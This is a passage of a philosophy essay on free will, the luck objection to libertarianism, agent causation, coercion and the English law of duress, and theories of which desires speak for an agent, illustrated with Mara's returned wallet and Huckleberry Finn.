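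Kane's main example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and call for help out of conscience, but also to hurry on out of ambition. Kane suggests that she makes two efforts at the same time, one to choose to help and one to choose to go on. The efforts interfere with each other, and this conflict makes it undetermined which will succeed. He supposes that the conflict amplifies tiny undetermined events in her brain, but grants that only science can show whether brains work like this. When one effort succeeds, she has made her choice.

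Kane compares her with a husband who, in a rage, swings his arm down on his wife's favourite glass table. Undetermined events in his nerves affect the force of the blow, so the table may or may not break. If it breaks, he can't blame chance, because he was trying to break it and succeeded. Similarly, a person who solves a mathematical problem despite a distracting noise deserves credit, even if it was undetermined whether she would solve it. In both examples, chance is an obstacle that the agent overcomes rather than the source of the action.

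The husband has only one aim, however, so if the table had survived, that would have been bad luck for him. The businesswoman is trying to make each choice, so whichever she makes, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, and for her own reasons. Kane calls this "plural voluntary control", the power to bring about either option on purpose and for reasons, without coercion or compulsion. No decision from Hobart's demon would meet these conditions, since it would not result from the man's own reasons and effort.

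Several critics find it irrational to try to do two incompatible things at once. Campbell (2024), in *Should Kane Abandon the Symmetry of Efforts of Will?*, answers that trying to perform both actions would certainly be irrational, but trying to make both choices isn't obviously irrational. Critics also point out that people do not notice themselves making two efforts when they are torn. Kane agrees, but thinks introspection does not show us everything that goes on when we decide.

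### The luck objection

Alfred Mele's luck objection is harder to answer. It involves two possible worlds with the same laws of nature and the same history up to the moment of choice. In both, the businesswoman has the same motives and makes the same two efforts with the same strength, but she stops to help in one and hurries on in the other. Because everything about her was the same until then, nothing about her explains the difference, and Mele concludes that it is just a matter of luck.

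The two efforts Kane describes help explain why either choice would be the businesswoman's own, but they do not remove this difference. Similarly, a man who owns both horses in a two-horse race is certain to own the winner, but his ownership does not settle which horse wins. Kane could object that the businesswoman makes the efforts herself, whereas the horses run without their owner's help. But she makes both efforts in both worlds, so they cannot explain why a different one succeeds in each.

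Kane (2021), in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, responds by giving up the simultaneous efforts. He borrows van Inwagen's example of John, who needs money and is wondering whether to steal from a church poor box. When John's reasons incline him towards stealing, he makes an effort to choose to steal, but his moral qualms resist this effort and make it undetermined whether it will succeed. If it fails, he makes no choice for the moment, not even to leave the money alone, and he may go on thinking until his reasons incline him the other way. On this account, the same deliberation never leads to opposite choices.

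Campbell reports an objection from Ishtiyaque Haji, who compares a world in which John's effort to choose to steal fails with one in which the same effort, after the same history, succeeds. Nothing about John explains why he becomes a thief in one world and remains undecided in the other. Campbell thinks the new account may make the problem worse. If John is first inclined to leave the money but his effort to choose this fails, he may think again, become inclined to steal, and succeed in choosing that. He would then have been unlucky twice, and luck could affect the outcome any number of times while he wavers. Campbell adds that Kane has given up something many libertarians want, the ability to choose either way after exactly the same deliberation, and concludes that the original account was better.

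Kane also asks what Mele means by "just a matter of luck". John chooses to steal knowingly, voluntarily and on purpose, for reasons that inclined him to it, and through an effort directed at that very choice. Kane thinks the luck objection is mistaken if it involves denying any of this, and loses much of its force otherwise. He admits that self-forming choices remain partly arbitrary, because the agent cannot have conclusive reasons beforehand for making one set of motives prevail. He calls each of these choices a "value experiment", whose justification lies partly in the future.

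This admission seems right, and it limits what Kane can claim. His theory shows how an undetermined choice can be intentional and express something the agent cares about. It does not show that she controls which of her concerns she acts on, except in the sense that she was trying to act on the one she did act on. Anyone who thinks blame requires more control than that will not be satisfied.

### The agent as a cause

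Some libertarians think that Kane is wrong about where control comes from. According to theories of agent causation, a person can cause a decision herself, and this involves more than states or events in her causing it. Roderick Chisholm defended such a theory in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964). He considers a man who shoots another. If the man's desires and beliefs made him fire, Chisholm argues, he was no more responsible than a weak dam that a flood breaks. If nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it. The remaining possibility is that the man himself caused something that no earlier event caused.

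Chisholm illustrates this with Aristotle's remark that a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. Muscles move the hand, and events in the brain make the muscles contract. But the man himself causes at least one event in the series, probably one in the brain. He need not know about this event, just as someone who picks up a staff moves many particles of air without knowing it.

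Chisholm thought the most difficult objection was that saying an agent caused a brain event adds nothing to saying that the event happened. There may be no other difference between the two cases, because the agent does nothing further to cause the event. Chisholm answered that in one case the agent caused the event and in the other he did not. He added that ordinary causation raises the same puzzle, since it is just as hard to say what we add when we say that one event caused another and did not merely come before it.

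The comparison helps Chisholm less than it may seem to. We can often find out whether one event causes another by preventing the first and seeing whether the second still occurs. But the agent is present with the same motives whether she decides to fire or not, so we cannot tell from her presence which decision she will make. Chisholm could reply that she causes a decision only when she exercises her power to do so, but her exercising it is what we wanted to understand.

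Hobart would suspect that the agent in this theory is the horse inside the engine. Later versions try to answer this worry by giving the agent's reasons a larger role. Timothy O'Connor, in *Agent causation*, describes people as "not wholly moved movers" and argues that the theory is compatible with ordinary explanations of action by reasons. In 2003, Randolph Clarke worked out a version, without endorsing it, in which the agent and her reasons cause the decision together. In these versions the decision comes from a person acting on particular motives, which is much of what Hobart wanted.

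Clarke points out in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”* that the luck objection applies to agent causation too. Suppose a woman judges it best to do something and then causes a decision to do it. In another world with the same laws and history, including the same judgement, she causes a decision not to do it. The difference still looks like luck, even though she causes the decision in both worlds.

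Pereboom disagrees. He argues that, on the agent-causal theory, the woman exercises her control in causing the decision, not through anything that happens beforehand. If we hold fixed both the earlier events and her exercise of control, the decision follows. He acknowledges that this is controversial. A critic can say that her exercise of control is what differs between the two worlds without any explanation, so Pereboom is not entitled to hold it fixed.

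Pereboom thinks that agent causation would give us the control that responsibility requires, but he doubts that we have it. He considers a large class of possible actions whose physical parts each have a probability of about 32 percent under the laws of physics. If free agents independently settle whether these actions occur, it would be a wild coincidence if they chose them close to 32 percent of the time. Clarke replies that nobody has given a good argument for exempting agents from statistical laws. If such laws also cover what agents cause, agents' choices should match the probabilities without any coincidence. But the replays would then produce figures like van Inwagen's, and the agent-causal theorist would again have to explain how an agent's choices differ from chance.

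### Does the agent settle the matter?

Pereboom's best-known argument targets libertarians who, by his classification, hold that only events, such as a person's having a desire, cause our decisions. (Kane now rejects this description of his own theory and says that the agent, as a complex system guiding its own processes, is also a cause.) Pereboom asks us to imagine someone whose moral motives favour one decision as strongly as her self-interested motives favour the opposite. Together, the events that might cause her decision leave each outcome equally probable, so they do not settle which occurs. On this theory, nothing else is causally relevant. Pereboom concludes that nothing settles the decision, including the agent, and that she therefore lacks the control she would need to deserve blame or praise.

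Pereboom calls this the disappearing-agent argument, because the agent seems to vanish just when we expect her to settle the matter. Unlike Velleman's complaint about the standard theory of action, this argument is compatible with the woman acting and making a decision. It also applies when her motives are not perfectly balanced. If her reasons made one decision 70 percent probable, they would still not settle whether she made it.

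Clarke thinks Pereboom moves too quickly from the claim that no earlier event settles the matter to the claim that nothing does. Libertarians expect an agent to settle an undetermined question only when she decides. To settle a question ordinarily means to resolve it conclusively. If it is open until noon whether Mara will decide to return the wallet, and she decides at noon to return it, she resolves the question by deciding. Pereboom's argument grants that she makes the decision, so it is hard to see what else she would have to do to settle the question.

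In reply, Pereboom explains that by "settling" he means controlling which action occurs, by determining it and making the difference. The libertarians he has in mind believe that control is a matter of causing things. A decision does not cause itself, so we have to look at its causes, which are only desires and beliefs that might equally have led to the opposite decision. Mele points out that agents decide and desires do not, and Laura Ekstrom makes a similar reply. Pereboom accepts that we talk this way, but he thinks that if such talk is true because certain events cause others, the problem returns as soon as we describe those events.

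Clarke anticipates part of this reply. He suggests that an agent's decision might be her causing herself to have an intention, and that this could consist in her desires and beliefs causing the intention. The agent would then settle the matter by causing something, although none of the underlying events settles it on its own. Pereboom answers that she still would not cause her decision, because the decision would be her causing of the intention, and he expects control over a decision to involve causing it. Clarke denies that we need this requirement. If Pereboom simply defines settling so that only an irreducible agent-cause can do it, his opponents can reasonably deny that free choice requires settling in that sense.

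Clarke seems to have the stronger argument here. Once we grant that a person makes a decision, we need an independent reason to deny that she settles what she decides. But his point is not enough for libertarians. As he emphasises, an agent might settle the same question in opposite ways in two worlds with the same past, and the luck objection applies to that difference as much as before.

### How much chance a choice can bear

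The argument of Hume, Hobart and Ayer succeeds when a choice is entirely independent of the agent's state. If Mara would have been just as likely to return the wallet whatever she wanted, believed or valued, the cause of her action would have had no more to do with her than the demon. We would learn nothing about her from her returning the wallet, and it would be unfair to blame her for failing to return it.

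Torn Mara, by contrast, had an even chance of returning the wallet because she has a conscience. Without it, she would have kept the money. When she returns the wallet, she acts on that conscience, so the owner has a reason to thank her. But up to the moment of decision, she was no better a person than the Mara who keeps the wallet in the next replay, since both had the same conscience and the same need for money. If people can deserve different treatment only when something about them explains why they acted differently, it is unfair to praise one Mara and blame the other.

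A smaller amount of chance is less of a problem. Suppose physicists discovered that honest people always have a one-in-a-million chance of acting on greed instead. It would be strange for the owner to withdraw his thanks, since honest Mara returned the wallet out of honesty, just as she would have if the chance had been zero. Compatibilists have no reason to think that very slight indeterminism would make every choice unfree.

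Besides showing that chance can be harmless, libertarians have to explain how the absence of determination could give a person control that she would otherwise lack. Pereboom once argued that it could not, because an agent plays no greater part in producing a decision when its causes do not determine it. Christopher Franklin persuaded him that this is not always true. If an agent is a cause in her own right but earlier events determine what she causes, removing that determination might give her the control that responsibility requires. Kane answers without appealing to a special kind of cause. He argues that if no choice in Mara's life had ever been open, she could never have done anything to make herself a different person, and her honesty would not ultimately be her own achievement.

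## Choices made under threat

Suppose a man threatens to break Mara's arm unless she returns the wallet. She understands the threat, cares more about her arm than about the cash, and takes the wallet back to its owner. Chance has little to do with her action. Her desires and beliefs explain it as well as they explain the honest return, yet most people would say she had no choice.

Aristotle discussed the same puzzle in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book III, chapter 1), using the example of a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would willingly throw goods away in ordinary conditions, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle called such actions mixed, but closer to voluntary than involuntary, because the captain chooses the act at the time and the movement of his limbs begins in him. Someone whom the wind carries off, by contrast, contributes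 nothing. Aristotle still thought that we sometimes pardon people who do wrong under pressure that nobody could bear, but that a person should die rather than do certain things.

Thomas Hobbes went further in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* (1651). He held that the man who throws his goods into the sea does so "very willingly" and acts freely, since he could refuse if he wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that Hobbes also thought agreements extorted by fear are valid. Few people would accept that. But if he and Aristotle are right that the captain acts voluntarily, we need another explanation of what a threat takes away.

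### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) provided the framework for most later discussions. He started from an account by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and revised it to deal with awkward cases. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a teaching handout, lists the seven conditions he arrived at. Applied to Mara, they imply that the man coerces her into not keeping the wallet if and only if:

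1. He threatens to bring about some consequence if she keeps it, and knows that he is threatening this.
2. The threatened consequence makes keeping the wallet a substantially less attractive option for her.
3. Part of his reason for deciding on that consequence is that it makes keeping the wallet worse for her.
4. She does not keep the wallet.
5. Part of her reason is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
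6. She knows that he has threatened her.
7. She would be worse off keeping the wallet and suffering the consequence than giving it up and not suffering it.

Nozick's third condition allows for coercion by someone who does not want the victim to comply, which Hart and Honoré had ruled out. For example, a robber may have bet a friend that his victim will refuse, but he still coerces her if she gives in. The sixth deals with misunderstandings. If a gunman shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" and the hearer stops because he thinks a rock is about to fall on him, the gunman has not coerced him. The seventh rules out cases like "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." This gives the other person a reason to stop talking, but the only consequence of going on is that he would not be heard.

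The fifth condition matters most for ownership, because a person can receive a threat and do what it demands for some other reason. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, describes a man, Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible for the action, although he may be responsible for the earlier decision. If he acts on his own decision, he is as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even if he would have given in to it. The same applies to Mara if she was already on her way to the owner's house when the man stopped her, and only her honesty kept her walking. As with Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it, we need to know which reason she acted on.

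### Threats and offers

Like a robber, a salesman tries to influence someone by making what he does depend on what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could be a robber's demand or a drug company's terms for a life-saving medicine. Nozick distinguished threats from offers using a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. Refusing a threat, unlike refusing an offer, would leave the person worse off than this baseline. The robber makes a threat because people who keep their money can normally expect to stay alive. A travel agent selling a holiday makes an offer because people who don't pay for one normally don't get one.

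The word "normal" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. Nozick showed that these can differ by describing a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day the owner says that he will not beat him tomorrow if, and only if, the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave can escape a beating he would otherwise receive, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat him at all. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, Nozick thought that we should use whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

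The statistical baseline gives the wrong answer here, because it would let the owner turn threats into offers by being cruel often enough. But the moral baseline has difficulties too. A police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot may be acting within her rights, yet she seems to be coercing him. Relying on preferences in every case, as Michael Gorr proposed, would count too many things as coercion. A worker might prefer to be paid for doing nothing, but an employer who says he will dismiss her if she does no work is not ordinarily coercing her.

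Frankfurt suggested comparing the proposal with what would have happened if the person making it had never intervened. By this test the slave owner's proposal is a threat, provided we imagine the slave's life without the owner, and not just without his latest proposal. David Zimmerman used a similar comparison to argue that even offers can coerce. Suppose an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island, while preventing anyone there from building a boat. The job is better than destitution, but she would be better off still if the employer had left her alone.

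None of these comparisons requires a difference in how the victim makes up his mind. The slave compares the beating with the task and prefers the task, whether we call the proposal a threat or an offer. Examining his internal state is therefore not enough to determine whether someone is coercing him. We also have to know what that person has done to him, and perhaps what that person owes him.

### Frankfurt's stricter view

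Frankfurt returned to the subject in *Coercion and Moral Responsibility*, first published in 1973. He begins with a prisoner who confesses because the police threaten to beat him. A court may throw out the confession as coerced, but the accomplices he has betrayed may think, perhaps rightly, that he should have taken the beating. So an act can be called coerced even when the person is responsible for it. Frankfurt wants to identify the kind of coercion that does remove responsibility.

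*Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), another teaching handout, explains Frankfurt's distinction between coercion and duress. Someone who hands over her wallet because it seems more sensible than taking a beating acts under duress. The decision is unpleasant, but it is still hers, and she is responsible for it. Coercion in Frankfurt's strict sense requires a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that the person cannot stop it from moving her, whatever she thinks is reasonable. She must also prefer not to be moved by that desire. His example is a person with a pathological terror of bees who gives in to the threat of a sting, even though he can see that the sting would be the lesser evil.

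This view explains how a threat could remove responsibility altogether, since the victim would resemble someone acting from a phobia or an addiction. It also oddly implies that a man is coerced by an offer of fame if he cannot resist it but wishes he didn't care about fame, and that Mara is not coerced if she calmly decides that the cash isn't worth a broken arm.

Few philosophers have followed Frankfurt in holding that coercion requires an overpowering desire. *Claiming responsibility for actions under duress* argues that a threat, unlike physical force, succeeds only if the victim takes part by deliberating. A robber relies on his victim's ability to see that her life is worth more than her purse. Brixel objects to theories that explain the unfreedom of coerced action by a defective relation between the agent and her own desires or ends. Mara's case supports this objection, because the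 problem is a man's threat to break her arm if she keeps the wallet, and there need be nothing wrong with the way she reasons.

Frankfurt can reply that responsibility is not the same as blame. If Mara gives a robber her own money, she may be fully responsible for the decision, but it was sensible, so there is nothing to blame her for. The reply works less well when a threat makes someone harm a third person. If the robber makes Mara hand over her neighbour's money instead, the neighbour has a complaint against her, and we need to know whether the threat excuses her.

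### When giving in is reasonable

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gives a different account, based largely on American law. The first of its two tests is whether the proposer would leave the victim worse off than she ought to be if she refused, usually by violating her rights. The second is whether she has any reasonable choice except to give in. The result of the second test depends on what she has to do as well as on what she stands to lose. In Kiener's examples, the threat of losing an arm may entitle someone to damage a car, but the threat of having her flowers trampled does not entitle her to kill.

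English law applies a similar idea in its defence of duress. According to the Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), the defence requires a threat of death or serious injury, to the defendant or someone else, that would be carried out immediately or almost immediately. If the defence succeeds, the defendant is acquitted. In *Regina v Graham (Paul)* (1981), the Court of Appeal asked whether "a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing the characteristics of this defendant" would have responded the same way. A defendant cannot rely on drink or drugs having weakened his will to resist.

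The House of Lords case *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005) shows how a jury might apply these ideas. Hasan admitted breaking into a house with a knife to steal the contents of a safe. He claimed that a man who boasted of several murders had threatened to harm him and his family if he refused. The trial judge asked the jury whether Hasan genuinely believed such a threat and acted because of it, and whether a reasonable person of his age and background, not a saint, would have done the same. The jury also had to decide whether he could have avoided the burglary without harm coming to his family, and whether he had voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew he was likely to be threatened. The jury convicted him.

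Frankfurt and the law would excuse different people. Suppose one man, terrified of bees, smashes a shop window to avoid a sting, while another calmly smashes it because a gunman will shoot his daughter if he doesn't. Frankfurt's account excuses the first man but leaves the second responsible for his decision. The law of duress can excuse the second but not the first, because fear of a bee sting would not move a person of reasonable firmness to smash a window.

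It seems fair to excuse both men, for different reasons. The first could not control himself. The second could, but it would be unreasonable to demand that he let his daughter die to save a window. Coercion excuses people in this second way, which does not depend on any weakness of will. Frankfurt could accept this and say that the second man is responsible but blameless. The disagreement would then mainly be about whether to say that a threat removes responsibility or only blame.

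### Killing under threat

Duress is a defence to almost every crime in England and Wales, including conspiracy to murder, but not to murder or attempted murder. In *R v Howe* (1987), the House of Lords confirmed that it is no defence to murder, whether the defendant killed the victim or helped the killer. Lord Hailsham argued that a reasonable man might reflect that an innocent person's life is worth at least as much as his own, so someone who kills to save himself cannot claim to have chosen the lesser of two evils.

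This is a good reason to deny that the killing is justified, but it does not show that nobody could be excused for it. We can excuse someone without thinking that he did the right thing, if we think we could not fairly have expected him to do better. The Law Commission recommended in 2006 that duress be a full defence to murder when the threat is of death or life-threatening harm. It argued that the law should not stigmatise a person for doing what an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude might have done.

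Jonathan Rogers objected that anyone who intentionally kills under threat decides that one innocent life is worth more than another, and that this is not his decision to make. He preferred a conviction for a lesser degree of murder, which would mark the value of the victim's life while letting the judge be lenient. William Wilson suggested a separate offence, so that the law would record the killer's responsibility without calling him a murderer. These proposals differ over how much a threat should excuse, but they treat the killing as something the threatened person does.

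The existing rule can be very harsh. In a case summarised by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (2007), a boy of 13 claimed he had been too frightened to disobey his father. The Court of Appeal held that duress was no defence to murder, however susceptible a defendant might be to it, but acknowledged that there might be grounds for criticising the law. The government did not adopt the 2006 recommendations. The Law Commission is now reviewing the subject again. According to its *Law of homicide* page, it expects to consult on defences in summer 2027 and publish its final report in 2028.

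### A storm and a pirate

Suppose Aristotle's captain meets pirates instead of a storm. They will sink his ship unless he throws the cargo overboard, so he has the same two options, with the same consequences. If he reasons in the same way and throws the cargo overboard, he seems no less free than he was in the storm. Frankfurt made this point with a traveller who must take one fork in a road to avoid an avalanche. He argued that the traveller is equally free whether an enemy would start the avalanche or it would happen naturally. English law also applies the same general principles to duress by circumstances as to duress by threats.

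In both versions, throwing the cargo overboard is the captain's own action. We learn as little about his values from it as we learn about Mara's from her return under threat. We could learn more from a more unusual response, such as throwing a passenger overboard to save the cargo. And if he had no reasonable alternative, the cargo's owner cannot fairly blame him for the loss, even though he caused it on purpose. Freedom from coercion is therefore more a condition for holding people accountable than for their acting at all.

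Unlike the storm, the pirates can be held accountable too, and the owner can demand compensation from them. They also wrong the captain by using his concern for his crew to make him carry out their plan. This helps explain why Hobbes was wrong about extorted agreements. If the captain promises a passing tug a fair fee for towing him out of a storm, he ought to pay it once he is safe. If he promises the pirates the same sum to leave him alone, he owes them nothing, even if he is just as frightened and makes the promise for the same reason.

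## Which states speak for the agent

People can feel pressure from their own motives similar to the pressure robbers and pirates put on them. Josh Hanagarne, a librarian with Tourette's syndrome, wrote that he saw the condition as a parasite and named it Misty. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* quotes him and a blogger with misophonia, a condition in which harmless repetitive sounds cause extreme distress. She felt as if a demon inside her rose up and raged.

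Mara might describe her compulsion in the same way. As she carries the wallet back with her sick child in her arms, she wants to be on the way to hospital and hates the urge that made her turn around. The urge is one of her internal states, as her honesty is in the ordinary version of the story, but her honesty seems to have an authority that the urge lacks. Philosophers say that a motive "speaks for" an agent when she identifies with it, or stands behind it, but they disagree about what identification consists in.

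Earlier compatibilists had no general account of which internal states make a choice the agent's own. Taylor (2010) explains in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes* that they considered people free when nothing stopped them from acting as they wanted. As psychologists learned more about addictions and compulsions, compatibilists added these to the list of obstacles, but they did not explain why some desires counted as obstacles and others did not.

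### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Harry Frankfurt offered an explanation in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). It relies on four terms:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as Mara's desire to return the wallet.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire.
- A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her all the way to action, or would move her if she acted.
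- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it, so he does not want the craving to become his will.

Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person. He called a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but does not care which of them moves it. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults sometimes act wantonly. A wanton may still be clever and reason carefully about how to get what it wants.

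To illustrate the theory, Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts whose cravings have the same physical cause and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to stay off it win. When the craving wins anyway, his will is not the will he wants. By forming this volition, he has identified himself with the desire to stay off the drug and withdrawn from the craving. Frankfurt thinks this explains how the addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own.

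The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and one may be stronger than the other, but he has no preference about which one he acts on.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But he has the will he wants, and the craving moves him partly because he wants it to. Frankfurt concludes that he takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for taking it.

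The three cravings are equally strong, so strength cannot be what makes the unwilling addict's craving alien to him. The men differ in what each wants his will to be. Similarly, Mara's compulsion does not speak for her, because she wants her concern for her child to move her instead. Honest Mara is content to act on her honesty. The Mara with the implanted wish is also content with what moves her, and Frankfurt would treat her like honest Mara because he thought the history of a person's desires makes no difference.

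### Why a higher desire should have more authority

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so bringing them into a conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them special standing. Suppose the unwilling addict's wish to be moved by his desire to stay clean is left over from a strict upbringing, and he doesn't care whether it prevails. He is then a wanton about his second-order desires, and it is hard to see why they should speak for him. We could require a third-order desire in their favour, but he might be just as indifferent to that one. The same question arises at whatever level we stop.

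Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and replied that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to a first-order desire. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson objected that if being decisive only means refusing to consider higher-order desires, it is arbitrary to stop there. If it means something that gives the desire its authority, then the commitment, not the hierarchy, explains identification. Watson added that people usually commit themselves to actions rather than desires. Someone who finds a wallet, for example, asks what is worth doing, not which of her desires she would like to be moved by.

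Frankfurt revised his account twice in response to such worries. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared a decisive commitment with the end of a calculation. Someone who has checked a sum can reasonably stop when she is confident that checking again would give the same answer. Similarly, a person can stop examining her desires when she expects more reflection not to change her mind, so stopping need not be arbitrary. But people can feel as detached from their decisions as from their desires. A man who resolved to become a lawyer to please his father may keep carrying out that resolution for years as if it were somebody else's.

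In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt proposed that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no interest in changing things, and since this is not a further desire or decision, it does not restart the regress. A depressed man who has no interest in changing anything, including desires he would once have fought, is a problem for this account. Frankfurt required that the lack of interest come from the person's understanding of his own state of mind. This excludes someone who has never noticed what moves him, but a depressed man may understand his condition well and still not care.

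### Values and policies

Watson's own theory starts from the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. They see no value at all in these acts, not even value that other considerations outweigh. More commonly, people value what they desire but desire it more strongly than its value to them warrants.

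Watson takes a person's values to be roughly the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Her values and beliefs together lead to her judgements about what to do, all things considered. She acts freely when her values determine what she does. But her motives can conflict with her judgements, and she acts unfreely when they prevent her from doing what she most values.

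This theory answers the regress. A person can reject one of her values only from the standpoint of others she still holds. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything. Her values as a whole therefore speak for her without support from a higher level.

Watson does not count every moral feeling as a value. He imagines a man who was raised to avoid divorce in all cases and who still recoils from it, although he sees no justification for staying married. The man feels guilt and thinks in words like "wicked", but his aversion is as independent of his present judgement as hunger is.

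People sometimes embrace a course of action they do not think best, and this is a difficulty for the theory. A woman may judge that she ought to spend Saturday visiting her aunt, go dancing instead, and enjoy every minute without feeling torn. Her dancing seems fully her own. Watson came to accept this, and in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) he called such cases "perverse".

Michael Bratman looks for authority in plans rather than in judgements of value. He focuses on self-governing policies, which are general intentions about how much weight to give one's desires in deciding what to do. For example, a man who often feels vengeful may have a policy of never treating his wish for revenge as a reason. He need not think revenge is worthless, since two people who agree about its value can adopt different policies. Bratman thinks these policies speak for a person because they organise her thought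 and action over time and connect her earlier choices with her later ones. He also requires her to be satisfied with the policy, which he takes to mean that it does not conflict with her other self-governing policies. The depressed man's listlessness is therefore not enough to give his desires authority.

Bratman's theory works best for people who have settled how they want to live. It works less well for a man who has never thought about courage but sees a stranger drowning and dives in wholeheartedly. He may have no policy about such desires, yet the rescue seems as much his own as anything he has done. Bratman can answer that acting on a policy is only one way of making an action one's own, but then we need an account of the other ways.

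### Coherence and caring

Another approach is to ask how well a motive fits the rest of a person's mind. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, proposes that a mental state belongs to an agent if and only if it is part of, or is partly grounded in, a coherent set of psychological states. He does not equate coherence with consistency. Laura Ekstrom had earlier required a person's own preferences to support one another and to aim at the same conception of the good. Matheson objects that someone may prefer to give to charity and also prefer not to, and may be responsible whichever she does.

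His test for coherence uses an ideal narrator who knows all of a person's mental states. An action comes from a coherent set if the narrator can tell an intelligible story about why the person did it. The story must draw on her memories, feelings, values and plans, not just on the motive that directly moved her. She doesn't need to be able to tell it herself, since people are often wrong about their own motives.

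In one of Matheson's examples, a stage hypnotist gives Larry a desire to rob a bank and a second-order volition to act on it. Larry meets Frankfurt's 1971 condition, but the narrator can say little more than that he robbed the bank because he wanted to and wanted to want to, since nothing else in him inclines him to robbery. Harry robs banks regularly. If the hypnotist only makes Harry's usual reasons more vivid to him one morning, the narrator can say much more about why he robs the bank, and Matheson holds him responsible.

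Matheson doubts that anyone can fully define coherence in simpler terms, so whether an action counts as the agent's own depends heavily on how good the story has to be. Suppose a cashier who has always been honest empties the till one afternoon, and nothing in her memories or plans seems to lead up to it. If we assume that some hidden resentment must explain the theft, almost any action will pass the test. If we conclude that the theft is not her own, we excuse her just because it was out of character.

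David Shoemaker and Chandra Sripada treat what a person cares about as central. On Sripada's account, caring involves a group of dispositions. A mother who cares about her daughter tends to act for her daughter's sake, to feel fear or joy as the girl's fortunes change, to judge that her interests matter and to resist the prospect of ceasing to care. Her care is deeper than an ordinary desire because it gives rise to many such desires, including the desire to drive the girl to football practice. An action is the mother's own, in the sense that matters for responsibility, if its motive expresses her cares.

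A care can cause a motive that does not express it. The mother's care for her daughter might make her so worried that she has a nervous urge to pull out her own hair, but that urge has nothing to do with the girl's good. Shoemaker and Sripada therefore require the content of the motive to be in harmony with the content of the care. A harder case is a mother who has a compulsion to check on her sleeping daughter every ten minutes, all night. Her motive fits her care, but she may be as helpless as the unwilling addict.

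Trivial wrongs cause the opposite problem. A man who drops a sweet wrapper in the street may not be serving anything he cares about, but we can still blame him for littering. A defender of the theory could say that his action shows how little he cares about the street. But if an action can reveal the agent by showing what he doesn't care about, the defender has to explain which missing cares count.

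### Huckleberry Finn and weakness of will

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that anyone who helps a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he decides to turn Jim in. But when two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he cannot bring himself to tell the truth and says the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for doing wrong.

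Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2002) that Huck is praiseworthy for protecting Jim, even though he acts against his own judgement. On her reading, Huck has talked with Jim and relied on him, and so has come to respond to him as a person much like himself, although he would never put it that way. He therefore acts on the considerations that make it right to protect Jim, without recognising them as reasons. Arpaly thinks this earns him more credit than he would deserve if his soft heart had simply happened to overpower his bad principles.

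Weakness of will has the same structure with the moral values reversed, as when Mara keeps the wallet in a weak moment despite her belief in honesty. Applied to the two cases, the theories have these implications:

| What speaks for the agent | Huck lies to protect Jim | Mara keeps the wallet in a weak moment |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order volitions (Frankfurt, 1971) | Not his own, if he wanted his sense of duty to move him | Not her own, if she wanted her honesty to move her |
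| Considered values (Watson) | Not his own | Not her own |
| Self-governing policies (Bratman) | Not his own, if his policy was to follow his conscience | Not her own, if her policy was to ignore such temptations |
| A coherent set of states (Matheson) | His own, because his friendship with Jim makes sense of it | Her own, because her money troubles make sense of it |
| Cares (Sripada) | His own, because he cares about Jim | Her own, so far as she cares about keeping her home |

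Huck is a problem for theories that identify the agent with what he endorses on reflection, because his reflection is worse than his feelings. Later in the novel, he writes a letter to tell Jim's owner where Jim is, then tears it up and accepts that he will go to hell for it. By then he has committed himself to helping Jim, so Frankfurt can count his later actions as his own. On Watson's 1975 theory they still are not, because Huck still believes he is doing wrong.

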